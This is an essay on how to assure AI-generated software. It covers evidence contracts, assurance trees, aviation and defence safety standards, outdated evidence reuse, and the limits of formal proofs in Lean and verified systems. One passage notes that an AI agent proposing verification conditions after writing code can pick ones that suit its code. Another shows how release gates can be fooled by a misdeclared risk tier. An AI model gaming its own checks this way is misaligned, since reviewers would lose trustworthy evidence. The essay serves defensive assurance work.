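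Their example is a service in which users may read only the documents they own. One guarantee is that no request by a user returns a document owned by somebody else, whether the user opens it directly, searches for it or exports it. Other guarantees cover expired logins and deleted documents. The required evidence includes property-based tests over sequences of requests, fuzzing of document identifiers, and mutation analysis, in which a tool plants small faults in the code that checks permissions. The tests have to catch every planted fault, which guards against a test suite that passes because it hardly tests anything.

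A person approves the contract before any code exists, so the builder cannot adjust the guarantees to fit what it has written. An AI agent may draft the contract, but it must list ambiguities as open questions instead of settling them itself. In the example, the open question is whether an administrator may read all documents, which a hospital would want to decide itself rather than leave to an agent.

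Sion and April argue that the required strength of evidence should rise with risk, as it already does in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. A contract for permission checks might require tests that catch every planted fault, while one for a text-formatting tool could accept a few example tests. Formal verification can replace testing for a critical guarantee if the code is suitable. These cases are illustrations, and Sion and April do not set out a scale of their own, so two teams could agree with the principle and still disagree about what evidence a patient register needs.

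People can also review the contract instead of the code. Its length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not on the amount of code, so it may still be short enough to review when the code is too long. Kleppmann makes a similar argument for reading specifications instead of code, but a contract also shows how well supported each claim will be.

At the end, the person deciding on release receives a report that marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. Sion and April do not combine the results into one score because they see no empirical basis for adding up different kinds of evidence. Their sample report covers a payment service in which a retry must never cause a second payment. It records a violation because the service stored two transactions after a payment request timed out and the customer's software tried again. It also lists simultaneous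 retries across several servers as not verified, because the test environment could not reproduce them. The account service has the same weakness, which would not be visible in a report that gave only "passed" or "failed".

The contract is still an untested idea. Sion and April ran an experiment on whether independent verifiers catch faults that a builder's own tests miss, but they gave the verifiers the specification directly and produced no contracts or reports.

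### Requirements that resist formalisation

Protocols and contracts work best when people can state a condition exactly. For other requirements, Murphy and colleagues propose "abductive vibe coding". "Abductive" means reasoning by forming hypotheses, and "vibe coding" means having an AI write software from informal instructions. The AI agent has to explain why its program is adequate, but nobody has to believe the explanation. The method assumes the agent knows nothing useful about the program, the world or the user's needs, so the agent can only suggest statements that, if true, would make the program adequate.

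The agent arranges its statements in a tree, much like an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. At the top is the claim that the program does what the user wanted. The agent breaks this claim into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again, until each is precise enough to check directly. If C is a claim and C₁ to Cₙ are the claims below it, the step between them is:

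**(C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ) implies C**

Automatic tools then check as many of the steps and lowest-level claims as they can. Everything they cannot confirm goes on a checklist for the user. If every item on the checklist is true, the program is adequate.

The program for detecting money laundering shows how much work this can save. The agent splits the rule against accusatory or speculative explanations into two claims. The first is that the program can produce only seven particular sentences, which static analysis can confirm from the code. The second is that none of the seven is accusatory or speculative. The user judges this by reading the sentences, such as "Multiple high-value transactions were recorded within the review period", and that judgement covers every account the program will ever examine.

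The method helps less with the requirement that the scoring follow good practice. The program adds six points for transactions involving a high-risk country and three for an account less than 90 days old. It flags an account at eight points and sends it for human review at four. A new account with a high-risk transaction therefore scores nine and is flagged, but mitigating facts can take off up to four points and reduce the outcome to a review. A tool can confirm that a higher score never leads to a milder decision. Somebody who knows about money laundering has to judge whether six, three and four are the right numbers, so that question stays on the checklist.

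The top of the tree also needs checking, because the agent translates the user's request into a more formal version. In the worked example, the user asked for a whole-number score, but the formal version accepts any real number, and the program returns a score rounded to two decimal places. The translation is on the checklist, so a careful user could catch the difference, but a hurried one might approve the translation and receive a valid argument for the wrong requirement.

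This method is weaker than a protocol in one respect, because the agent proposes the conditions after the program exists and can choose ones that suit the code. Sion and April's contract exists partly to prevent this. But Murphy and colleagues' method can handle requirements that nobody knew how to state exactly in advance. They describe it as ongoing work and have not yet evaluated it, so it is unknown how long the checklists would be for a large program.

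### The core argument

These proposals differ in detail but support a common argument:

1. Nobody can show that a program is acceptable without first settling which programs would be acceptable.
2. People can settle this without choosing a method of checking. The rule that a repeated request must change nothing means the same whether a theorem prover or a set of tests examines it.
3. No single method suits every condition. A prover can deal with the rule on repeated requests, a response time needs measurement on real machines, and a person has to judge whether a sentence is accusatory.
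4. Methods also differ in cost and in how much confidence they give, while failures differ in how much harm they do.
5. The evidence required for each condition should therefore depend on what the available methods can show and on the harm that a failure could cause. Formal proof is the right requirement for some conditions, but it is not a general requirement for using the code.

An advocate of formal proof can agree that a team should set the target before choosing the method, and that some conditions need measurement or human judgement. The disagreement is about provable conditions that a team chooses only to test. The argument for proportionate evidence holds for these conditions only if people can judge the possible harm in advance and tell how much confidence the weaker evidence deserves.

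## How safety standards scale evidence to risk, and how the scaling can fail

Aviation, industrial control and defence have matched evidence to risk for decades. Engineers rank software by the harm it could cause, and the rank determines what evidence they must produce. For a time, British defence also required formal proof for its most critical software.

### How aircraft software gets its level

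Makers of commercial aircraft follow DO-178C. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, accepts the standard as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* and expects applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level. An objective is a result to demonstrate, for instance that the source code complies with the design.

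The level depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft, not on who wrote the code. Engineers determine it in a safety assessment of the whole system before they apply DO-178C. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017), the scale runs from catastrophic, which could mean several deaths and the loss of the aircraft, to no effect on safety. These correspond to levels A and E. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for verifying such software, gives these figures for the top three levels:

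| Level | Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 8 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but about four times as many require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer must do the checking. Much of the extra assurance therefore comes from independent checking.

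A team that satisfies all 71 objectives has not shown that its software fails only once in a billion hours, a rate far too low for ordinary testing to confirm. The National Research Council criticised certification schemes that infer such a rate from the process a team followed, writing that such claims "have no scientific basis."

More effort doesn't always give more confidence either. The most critical aircraft software must undergo a demanding form of testing called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For example, if a command takes effect only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The Council cites a study in which this testing did not reliably catch a class of bugs that static analysis finds easily.

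MC/DC testing is expensive too. Chapman reports in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that Lockheed saved 80% of its planned budget for this testing on a transport aircraft's mission computer. Lockheed had written most of the code in SPARK, a language designed for analysis and proof, and analysed it before testing. Chapman worked for the company behind SPARK, but he also credits Lockheed's mature processes and formal requirements.

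Aviation's safety record is nevertheless good. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that investigators had attributed no deaths to software that implemented its requirements incorrectly since DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, appeared in 1992. This excludes accidents in which software correctly followed a wrong specification.

The Council describes one such accident, in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993 and aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on. To prevent reverse thrust in flight, the software kept it off until the landing gear on both sides was compressed. The aircraft was on the ground, but the gear was not yet compressed. The aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment, with fatal results. Assigning the software a higher level would have helped only if the extra scrutiny had covered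 the assumption that the gear would be compressed whenever the aircraft was on the ground.

### Where proof can replace tests

Under DO-178B, companies struggled to get credit for formal methods, mathematical techniques that include formal proof. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes a user's complaint that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a project that used them. DO-178C therefore came with a supplement, DO-333, which lets a company choose, even at level A, whether to use formal methods for a few objectives or as its main evidence for many.

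Replacing tests takes more than a finished proof, because tests also have a second use. Engineers measure which parts of the code the tests execute, and the gaps can reveal missing tests, inadequate requirements or code that nobody asked for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 substitutes four other activities:

- Cover: engineers show that they have verified every requirement, and they justify every assumption behind the proofs.
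- Complete: they show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- Data flow: they show that the code has no unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs.
- Extraneous code: they look for code that corresponds to no requirement, using review or some other analysis that is not formal.

A rule about unique identifiers alone would fail the completeness check for the account service, because it doesn't say what the service must return for a valid request. Moy and Ledinot warn that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement, and a person still has to review the list of requirements.

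Airbus has used proof in place of some unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. An engineer writes down what must be true before and after each function runs, a separate step produces the C code, and a tool tries to prove that the code matches what the engineer wrote. Engineers also check that the compiler preserves what they proved. They still test how the parts work together, because the higher-level requirements are in ordinary language and timing and hardware matter. Even with these additions, Airbus found that proof took less effort than unit testing, especially when the code changed later.

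Dassault tried formal verification on flight-control software for its Falcon jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. It wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could violate any of the software's few hundred assumptions. One automatic analysis settled about 85% of them, and deductive proof settled the rest. Engineers had previously justified these assumptions by hand, so Dassault could not compare the cost of proof with that of testing. Employees of both companies involved helped write this account, so independent figures would be more convincing.

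Aviation thus supports the argument that even dangerous software can be acceptable without complete formal proof. The alternative can still be expensive, though. Moy and Ledinot note that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

### A recommendation that is too vague

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, encourages formal methods more directly. It "highly recommends" them for the most critical software, according to *The Use of Formal Methods*, a critique that proposes improvements to the standard. The critique objects that the recommendation covers a whole class of techniques and leaves unclear what a developer must show.

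It describes an experienced engineer who uses a theorem prover to show that a design meets its requirements. Most people would agree that the engineer has used formal methods. If a summer intern did the same work to learn the tool, the company could still record that it had used formal methods, even though the intern might have misunderstood the requirements or the tool. Neither proof would show that the code follows the design. For the account service, a team could prove that the design never creates duplicates and then accept code from an AI agent that departs from the design.

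The critique lists 26 specific tasks, drawn up with a group of senior software engineers, so that an assessor can ask about each one. It also proposes requiring developers to demonstrate rigorously that the design meets the requirements, that the source code follows the design and that the compiled program follows the source code. Developers would also have to show that run-time errors cannot contribute to dangerous failures.

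This is close to what advocates of formal proof want, because standards mostly regulate how people develop software, and nobody has reliably shown that a given process causes good software. That objection is more serious when an AI agent writes the code, because much of the process that assessors would normally inspect happens inside a model.

### When Britain required formal methods

The closest precedent for requiring proof is Defence Standard 00-55, which the UK Ministry of Defence issued for safety-critical software in military equipment. The Ministry released a draft in 1989 and an interim standard in 1991. Controversy over the standard centred on its requirement for formal methods, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*.

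According to Chapman, the interim standard called for a formal specification of the system's behaviour, formal proof about both the specification and the code, fully independent verification, and static analysis of properties such as timing and memory use. The first system to attempt all of this was SHOLIS, a shipboard computer that advises a crew whether a helicopter can operate safely in the current conditions. About eight engineers built it in 1996 and 1997, sharing one server. The program had about 14,000 statements, and the engineers had to establish about 9,000 verification conditions for the proofs about its code.

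Even on SHOLIS, the engineers used different levels of evidence for different parts of the software. They proved all of it free of certain run-time errors, but proved only the safety-critical code correct against its specification. They also proved that the code maintained the system's main safety properties. Under a mandate for proof, somebody therefore still had to decide which code was critical.

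Chapman and Amey, who both worked for the company that built SHOLIS, report that the project went well. Chapman reports that proof found faults more cost-effectively than traditional testing. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, adds that nobody reported errors during sea trials and initial deployment. Acceptance tests had earlier revealed a few problems outside the formal model, some involving requirements that the model could not express. For example, the system had to keep working while someone replaced its circuit boards. One successful project with skilled engineers cannot show that the whole defence industry could have done the same.

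Amey recalls that company representatives lined up at the standard's launch to say that it wouldn't work and that nobody should even try it. Chapman describes a common belief that proof required a doctorate in mathematics and lacked usable tools. SHOLIS is a reasonable answer to both objections, since its engineers needed only the qualifications that safety-critical work already demanded. Amey suspects that some of the hostility came from expert programmers who feared losing their special status, but his only evidence is his own experience.

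The standard's second issue, in 1997, set out more clearly how its demands rose with risk. It used safety integrity levels (SILs), a scale on which 4 is the most critical. Escher Technologies' *Software Development and Verification to UK Defence Standard 00-56 with Formal Methods* says that formal specification was mandatory at levels 3 and 4. At lower levels, developers could omit some techniques if they justified the omission.

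### The move to safety cases

The Ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005. It had just revised a companion standard, 00-56, which now specified what suppliers had to demonstrate but not how. Hamilton (2005), in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, explains that this gave suppliers more flexibility, particularly for systems with off-the-shelf components. It is hard to impose a development method on a component that somebody else has already finished. This reason for the change does not imply that proof had failed where engineers used it.

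The next issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), required suppliers to produce an assurance case, which it called a safety case. Its argument had to be "commensurate with the potential risk", and with the system's complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances.

"Potential risk" meant the risk without any safeguards. If the definition counted safeguards, a supplier could claim that they made the system low-risk and then offer only weak evidence that they worked. It also makes sense to include unfamiliarity, because a team with little experience of how a new AI model fails has reason to ask for more evidence about the model's code than the possible harm alone would suggest.

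However, suppliers now had to decide how much evidence was enough. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a paper proposing a framework for that decision, calls it one of the most subtle questions in building a safety argument. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, writes that the Ministry had expected 00-56 to give software guidance, but that this "proved elusive" despite several attempts. Engineers kept downloading the obsolete 00-55. Escher Technologies, which sells proof tools, says that suppliers often used it for guidance, while others turned to DO-178C or IEC 61508.

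The Ministry of Defence eventually reissued 00-55. The new version has five objectives, none of which names a method. The last is that confidence "shall be commensurate" with the software's contribution to the system's risk. The 2005 change solved the problem of a rule that did not suit every component, but it left many suppliers unable to tell what the risk required. Proposals that ask for proportionate evidence for AI-generated code without defining a scale are likely to have the same trouble.

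### Claims about properties instead of whole programs

The National Research Council's 2007 report suggests a more precise way to match evidence to risk. A developer should state which properties users can rely on, how reliable each one is and which assumptions about the environment it depends on. Different properties of the same system can then need different degrees of confidence.

The Council's example is a railway signal. A false "stop" might be tolerable once in 10,000 hours because it only delays a train. A false "go" could kill people, and might be tolerable only once in 100 million hours. A single level for the whole signal would hide that difference. The account service's failures also differ in severity. If it wrongly refuses a registration, a receptionist loses a few minutes, but if it attaches a request to the wrong patient's record, a doctor may rely on another person's allergy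 information.

The developer then has to support these claims with a dependability case, an argument that combines evidence about the software with evidence about its environment. Independent reviewers must be able to follow the case, and as a rule of thumb, the Council says, reviewing it should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to construct. The Council also expects developers to plan the case from the start, since collecting strong evidence about finished software is usually impractical. An AI agent that generates a large program first and looks for evidence afterwards would go against this advice.

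The Council considers testing indispensable even for software proved correct, because tests exercise the whole system, including parts that an analysis has to make assumptions about. But it says that testing is rarely enough for high dependability, and that analysis will usually add confidence at lower cost when the demands are greatest. If developers cannot get sufficient evidence at a reasonable cost, they may have to build a simpler system or none at all.

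This makes proportionate evidence stricter than it may sound, because a weak case is unacceptable even when the cost is high. The Council still leaves experts to decide when the evidence is sufficient, so its approach can fail if they misjudge the risk.

### A risk judged too low

Engineers estimate risk from assumptions about how people will use a system. The Council describes a protection system for an industrial process that may fail once in every thousand demands. Its designers expect at most ten demands a year, or about one failure in a century. If the plant actually makes 500 demands a year, the system will fail about once every two years, even though its failure rate per demand is the same.

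The Council's answer is to take such a system out of service, or protect the plant in some other way, until somebody has re-examined the case. The Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard also required suppliers to record the assumptions and calculations behind each risk estimate, so that others could reconstruct it, and to review the estimates throughout the contract. Both precautions depend on somebody comparing the assumptions with what happens in practice, which for the protection system could be as simple as counting the demands on it.

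Risk can also grow as people start to rely on a system. The Council calls this "criticality creep" and gives the example of a moving map in a cockpit, which is not essential for flight until pilots come to depend on it. A hospital might introduce the account service to send appointment reminders and accept it on modest evidence. If doctors later use its records to look up allergies, the possible harm is much greater even though the code hasn't changed.

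Designers can limit the damage by isolating the critical functions. The hospital could keep allergy records in a separate system that does not rely on the account service. Otherwise, it has to reassess the service for its new use.

Formal proof offers some protection against these mistakes. If every component came with a proof, a property proved for a low-risk use would still hold when the use became critical, as long as the proof's assumptions still held. But a team chooses which properties to prove, and it will probably prove less about a component it considers harmless.

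### Software reused in a more dangerous place

The Ariane 4's guidance software was dependable on that rocket. When engineers reused it on the Ariane 5, its assumptions about the environment no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. The software came from a high-risk product, so the failure shows that a high level of assurance in one system does not guarantee safety in another.

The Council also mentions the USS Yorktown, a US Navy warship whose propulsion failed in September 1997 after a software crash that would have been only a nuisance in an office. An engineer attributed the failure to the way the ship's systems incorporated a commodity operating system without enough separation between processes.

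Developers often defend reusing a component because it has worked for years. The Council gives this argument limited weight because even millions of users may not encounter every state of a complicated program, and a new environment can expose others. It would allow a commercial component in a critical system only with an explicit case for that use. The hospital could still reuse a discussion forum's account service, but it would need to check the forum's assumptions and collect any missing evidence.

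AI agents could make this mistake more common, because they can copy or import a component without knowing what evidence supported it. An admission rule could require every component to carry a record of its intended use and assumptions, and reject any component used in a way that doesn't match that record.

### Pressure to choose a lower level

A lower level saves money. According to Rapita Systems, moving aircraft software from level B to level C removes seven objectives and thirteen independence requirements. Anyone facing a deadline therefore has a reason to argue that a failure would be "major" rather than "hazardous".

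One protection is to give the decision to people who do not benefit from a low rating. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* notes that in aviation, the system's life-cycle processes determine the level, not the software standard. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) says that only designated accountable persons can judge whether a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Contractors must still reduce risks but cannot approve the result themselves.

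Software can enforce part of this separation. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* tested a release gate, a program that decides whether a new version may go into use. In one scenario, a team submitted a system from the highest risk tier as if it belonged to the lowest. A gate that relied on the team's own list of checks let it through, as did one that verified only the signatures on the evidence. A stricter gate tied the evidence for the risk classification to a digital fingerprint of the system's intended use and setting. Changing the declared tier changed the fingerprint, so the old evidence no longer matched and the gate stopped the system.

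This prevents a team from quietly changing the rating after somebody has approved it. It does not help if the authorised assessor was wrong or gave in to pressure, because the gate depends on assessors reporting honestly. An organisation would also need independent reviewers to check some of the low ratings.

### Evidence that no longer fits the code

A change to the system can invalidate even a correct level and good evidence. The National Research Council treats a modified system as a new one, since a local change can affect unchanged code. Rerunning every check after every change would be safest, but it is expensive when AI agents produce thousands of changes a day. Teams therefore reuse earlier results for the parts that seem unaffected.

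*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* sets out when this is safe. Let D be the set of inputs that a team has declared for a check, and let D* be the set of everything that could change the check's result. The declaration is sound if:

**D\* ⊆ D**

If nothing in D has changed, then nothing in D* has changed either, so a deterministic check would give the same result again and the old result can stand in for a new one. If the declaration omits an input, that input can change while the old evidence still looks valid.

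To find out how often this happens, the study replayed 38,083 recorded changes from 714 public projects, collected in October 2026. The projects used Data Version Control, a tool for building data sets and AI models in stages. Developers declare what each stage depends on, and the tool reruns a stage only if a declared dependency changes. The study treated each stage as a check and its output as the evidence. It then analysed the code to find undeclared files that each stage imported or read, and looked for cases where one of these files had changed but the tool would have reused the old output.

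The tool's rule avoided 83.4% of the work, but 3.3% of changes led to the reuse of at least one outdated result, and 31% of projects were affected at some point. The problem was most common in stages that evaluate a model, where 4.9% of reused results were outdated, compared with 2.0% in stages that prepare data. This is worrying because people are most likely to use evaluation results as evidence for a release.

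Some outdated results were still correct. A manual audit of 40 cases confirmed a missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes plausibly altered the output. On that basis, about 1.2% of all changes led to the reuse of a result that may have been materially wrong. Of 40 attempted reruns, only three produced a usable comparison, and the output had changed in one. The missing declarations are therefore well established, but there is little direct evidence that they caused harm.

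In January 2024, for example, developers at the office that values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois, corrected a line in the script that evaluates how fair and uniform the valuations are. They had not declared the script as a dependency, so the tool would have kept the old evaluation. The replay found outdated reuse in 83 of the project's 264 changes before August 2024, when the developers declared their scripts, and in none of the 141 changes after.

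The study compared several ways of deciding what to rerun:

| Rule | Stages rerun | Changes that reused outdated results | The same, counting changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the declared dependencies | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code automatically | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and the list of installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
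| Rerun everything if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Adding imported code seems well worth the extra effort, though some of the improvement was bound to appear because the study used much the same analysis of imports to decide which results were outdated. Cook County provides more independent support, because its developers chose the remedy themselves. The analysis can also miss dependencies, such as files whose names a program computes as it runs. These were public data projects, so the percentages may not apply to safety-critical software.

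Random rechecking helps less than one might expect. If a team reruns a fraction r of its reused checks, and a missing dependency matters in n releases, the chance of never noticing it is:

**(1 − r)ⁿ**

If 10% of reused results are rechecked, a problem that recurs in 20 releases has about a 12% chance of escaping, assuming a rerun always reveals it. New gaps also keep appearing as developers add files. In the replay, rechecking at this rate and repairing each gap it exposed reduced outdated reuse by at most 22%. Treating the first discrepancy as a warning about all the declarations, and adding imports automatically from then on, reduced it by up to 55%.

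Formal proof has an advantage here because a machine can often recheck all the proofs after each change. Chapman estimated that, with the computers available a few years after SHOLIS, engineers could reproduce its entire proof overnight. They would not have to guess which proofs a change had affected.

But rechecking a proof covers only what the proof describes. Suppose an AI agent removes the database constraint that stops two simultaneous requests from creating duplicate patients. The account service's code has not changed, and the proof that a repeated request changes nothing still passes because it assumes that requests arrive one at a time.

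## What a finished proof leaves unproved

The proof that repeating a request to the account service changes nothing is correct, but a hospital that relies on it can still end up with two records for one patient. Advocates of formal proof have to explain how this can happen and whether proving more would prevent it.

A short formula shows what a proof checker confirms. In the notation of Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, which proposes a way to check AI-generated work against the request behind it, M is the program or a model of it, A stands for the assumptions about its surroundings, and φ is the property it should have:

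**M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ)**

The conclusion of a finished proof is that M, a model of the program, has the property φ as long as the assumptions A about its environment hold. This conclusion can be true and still mislead people if φ isn't what they wanted, or if M and A don't match the real program and the place where it runs. The proof checker may also contain an error, in which case the conclusion may be false.

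### Between intent and specification

Suppose the hospital registers newborns under their mother's number until they receive their own. The account service comes with a proof that no two records ever share an identifier. When a nurse tries to register a baby, the service finds the mother's record and returns it, as the specification requires, and the baby's allergies end up in the mother's file. The requirement is wrong for this hospital, so a more thorough proof wouldn't help.

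Experts can disagree about a requirement too. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines. Each had a machine-checked proof, but the team found 16 bugs, one of which concerns the same property as the account service. A server in the IronFleet system recognised and ignored repeated requests. The team disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification because the specification did not require the feature.

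IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this. They had proved linearizability, which roughly requires several copies to behave like a single one, and they did not take that to include handling each request exactly once. They said the application could remove duplicates itself, and they added a comment to the code stating the limit. That is a fair defence of the proof, but a programmer who had seen only the words "formally verified" would probably not have known to remove the duplicates.

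A specification can also be so faulty that a proof of it is worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI model that had to translate a deliberately wrong piece of algebra into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, an "if" statement with an impossible condition is true whatever follows it, so the wrong algebra became provable.

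Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the originals only 60.5% of the time. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells verification and audits, so it benefits if customers think specifications need expert attention. But anyone can check the algebra example by hand.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests tests for readers who come across that claim. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. He shows two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

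An expert can easily spot that slip, but others are harder to spot. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. The company Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

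Buzzard next asks whether the code compiles, because Lean checks a proof by compiling it. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and his own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He could confirm that the proof compiled only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When independent readings agree

One way to catch a bad specification is to have two people or models formalise the same requirement separately and compare the results. Shashank tested this with Claude models, which wrote 98 formal versions of requirements for four hardware designs. All 98 were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. A team that trusted a proof against a single AI-written version would have approved 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%.

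Shashank's system, the Formal Context Protocol, approves a formal version of a hardware requirement only if a second version, written separately, means the same in the context of the other requirements. It approved none of the 244 violations. But it is so cautious that, on the reference designs, it accepted only 31 of 104 formal versions without sending them to a person. All 45 disagreements between the two versions came from real errors. Agreement was less reliable, as it was right nine times and wrong twice.

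A later study of ordinary code shows how agreement can mislead. The request was for a gift card that holds at most $500 and earns a $5 bonus on loads of $100 or more. The program had to refuse any load that would take the card over the limit, but the request left open whether the bonus counted toward it. Under a literal reading of the request, the program must accept a load of $495.01 on an empty card because the load itself is within the limit. The bonus then raises the balance to $500.01, over the limit.

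Both models that formalised the request, and all three that wrote code for it, assumed that the bonus counted and that the program should refuse the load. Proofs confirmed that the code satisfied this shared reading, but the system had approved three violations of the literal request. Shashank then added another formal version that had to read the ambiguous phrase the other way. This removed all three false approvals, though he designed the remedy after seeing the failure.

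Counting the bonus is arguably more sensible. It was an error only because Shashank had chosen the literal reading as the intended one, and a real shop might well have preferred the models' version. But the shop could not have used a prover to find out which version it was getting. All the models came from the same family, so people or models from outside it might have disagreed more often and exposed the ambiguity.

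### Between the model and the running system

The account service's proof assumed that requests run one at a time. The real service needs at least two steps to register a patient, a lookup and an insert, and the hospital may run it on two servers that share a database. Suppose a receptionist and a nurse register the same new patient at the same moment:

1. Server A looks up the identifier and finds nothing.
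2. Server B looks up the identifier and finds nothing.
3. Server A inserts a record.
4. Server B inserts another record.

Both servers computed f(x, s) correctly from the same records, s. The theorem describes what happens when a request arrives after the records have changed to s', but neither server read s'. If each server does its lookup before its insert, the four steps can happen in six orders. Four of these put both lookups before either insert and so create a duplicate. Duplicates are still uncommon because two people rarely register the same patient at the same instant, so ordinary tests can easily miss the fault.

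Engineers can improve the model by treating the lookup and the insert as separate steps and adding a constraint that makes the database reject a second record. They can then prove that no order of steps leaves a duplicate. This proof depends on the database enforcing the constraint. If the two servers write to separate copies of the database that synchronise later, that assumption may fail, and the engineers would have to model the synchronisation as well. Each extension covers more of the real system, but the proof still depends on assumptions about what lies outside the model.

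Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were at this boundary, in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Nine of those eleven made servers crash or hang. In Verdi, one of the systems, the server was written as if a client's request would always arrive in one piece, although the network can deliver it in several. It also discarded its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data.

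One of the eleven is harder to classify. A function that a tool had generated from proved code crashed when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was right, but it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages are proved to preserve a program's meaning. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently mistranslated some valid program.

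CompCert had six such errors, all in the unproved front end that first processes the source code. Two other bugs came from its model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions that the processor could not represent, but another program, the assembler, rejected them, so no faulty program resulted. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

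The proof of lean-zip, the compression library that de Moura uses as his main example, also leaves some code uncovered. It shows that decompression recovers the original data, which de Moura (2026) sums up in the slides *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." But no theorems cover the code that reads a ZIP archive's headers, which state the sizes of its contents. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent exploited this gap with a 156-byte file. The file's header gave a size of several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

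At least lean-zip's proofs are about the code that runs, because both are written in Lean. For a program in another language, an AI agent may write a separate model of the program and prove theorems about the model. Tolmach and Klaus warn that the model may leave out an error path, and then no proof about the model will reveal the omission. They cite a benchmark in which AI systems wrote formal models of existing distributed software. The models scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When the researchers asked Claude for a model of Etcd, a data store, it returned something close to the published description of Raft, the general protocol that Etcd implements.

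The safest remedy is a mechanical translator from code to model, ideally one that has itself been proved correct. An easier one is to run the program and the model on the same generated inputs and look for differences. Even with a good model of a protocol, an implementation can have bugs. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement Raft, which has a formal specification. Antithesis sells testing, but it also credits formal specification with preventing far more bugs than remain.

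### Errors in the trusted base

The agent that tested lean-zip found a second fault, in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on. If a program requested close to the most memory a 64-bit number can express, the size calculation wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes, and the program could write far more data than that space could hold. No theorem about lean-zip could rule this out, because they all assumed that the runtime worked.

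An error in compiled code can even lead to a false theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme request, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave the whole text. Because Lean lets users settle some questions by running compiled code, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. A careful reader could have caught this, because Lean listed the proof's axioms and one of them showed that the proof relied on the compiler.

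The kernel bug behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 left no such clue. When Lean's kernel processes certain nested definitions, it builds auxiliary versions of them. If a definition accepted an argument but never used it, the argument could drop out of the auxiliary version before the kernel had checked it. An ill-formed expression in that argument could then be used to prove anything. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the flaw to prove that 0 = 1, with full kernel checking switched on and no axioms reported.

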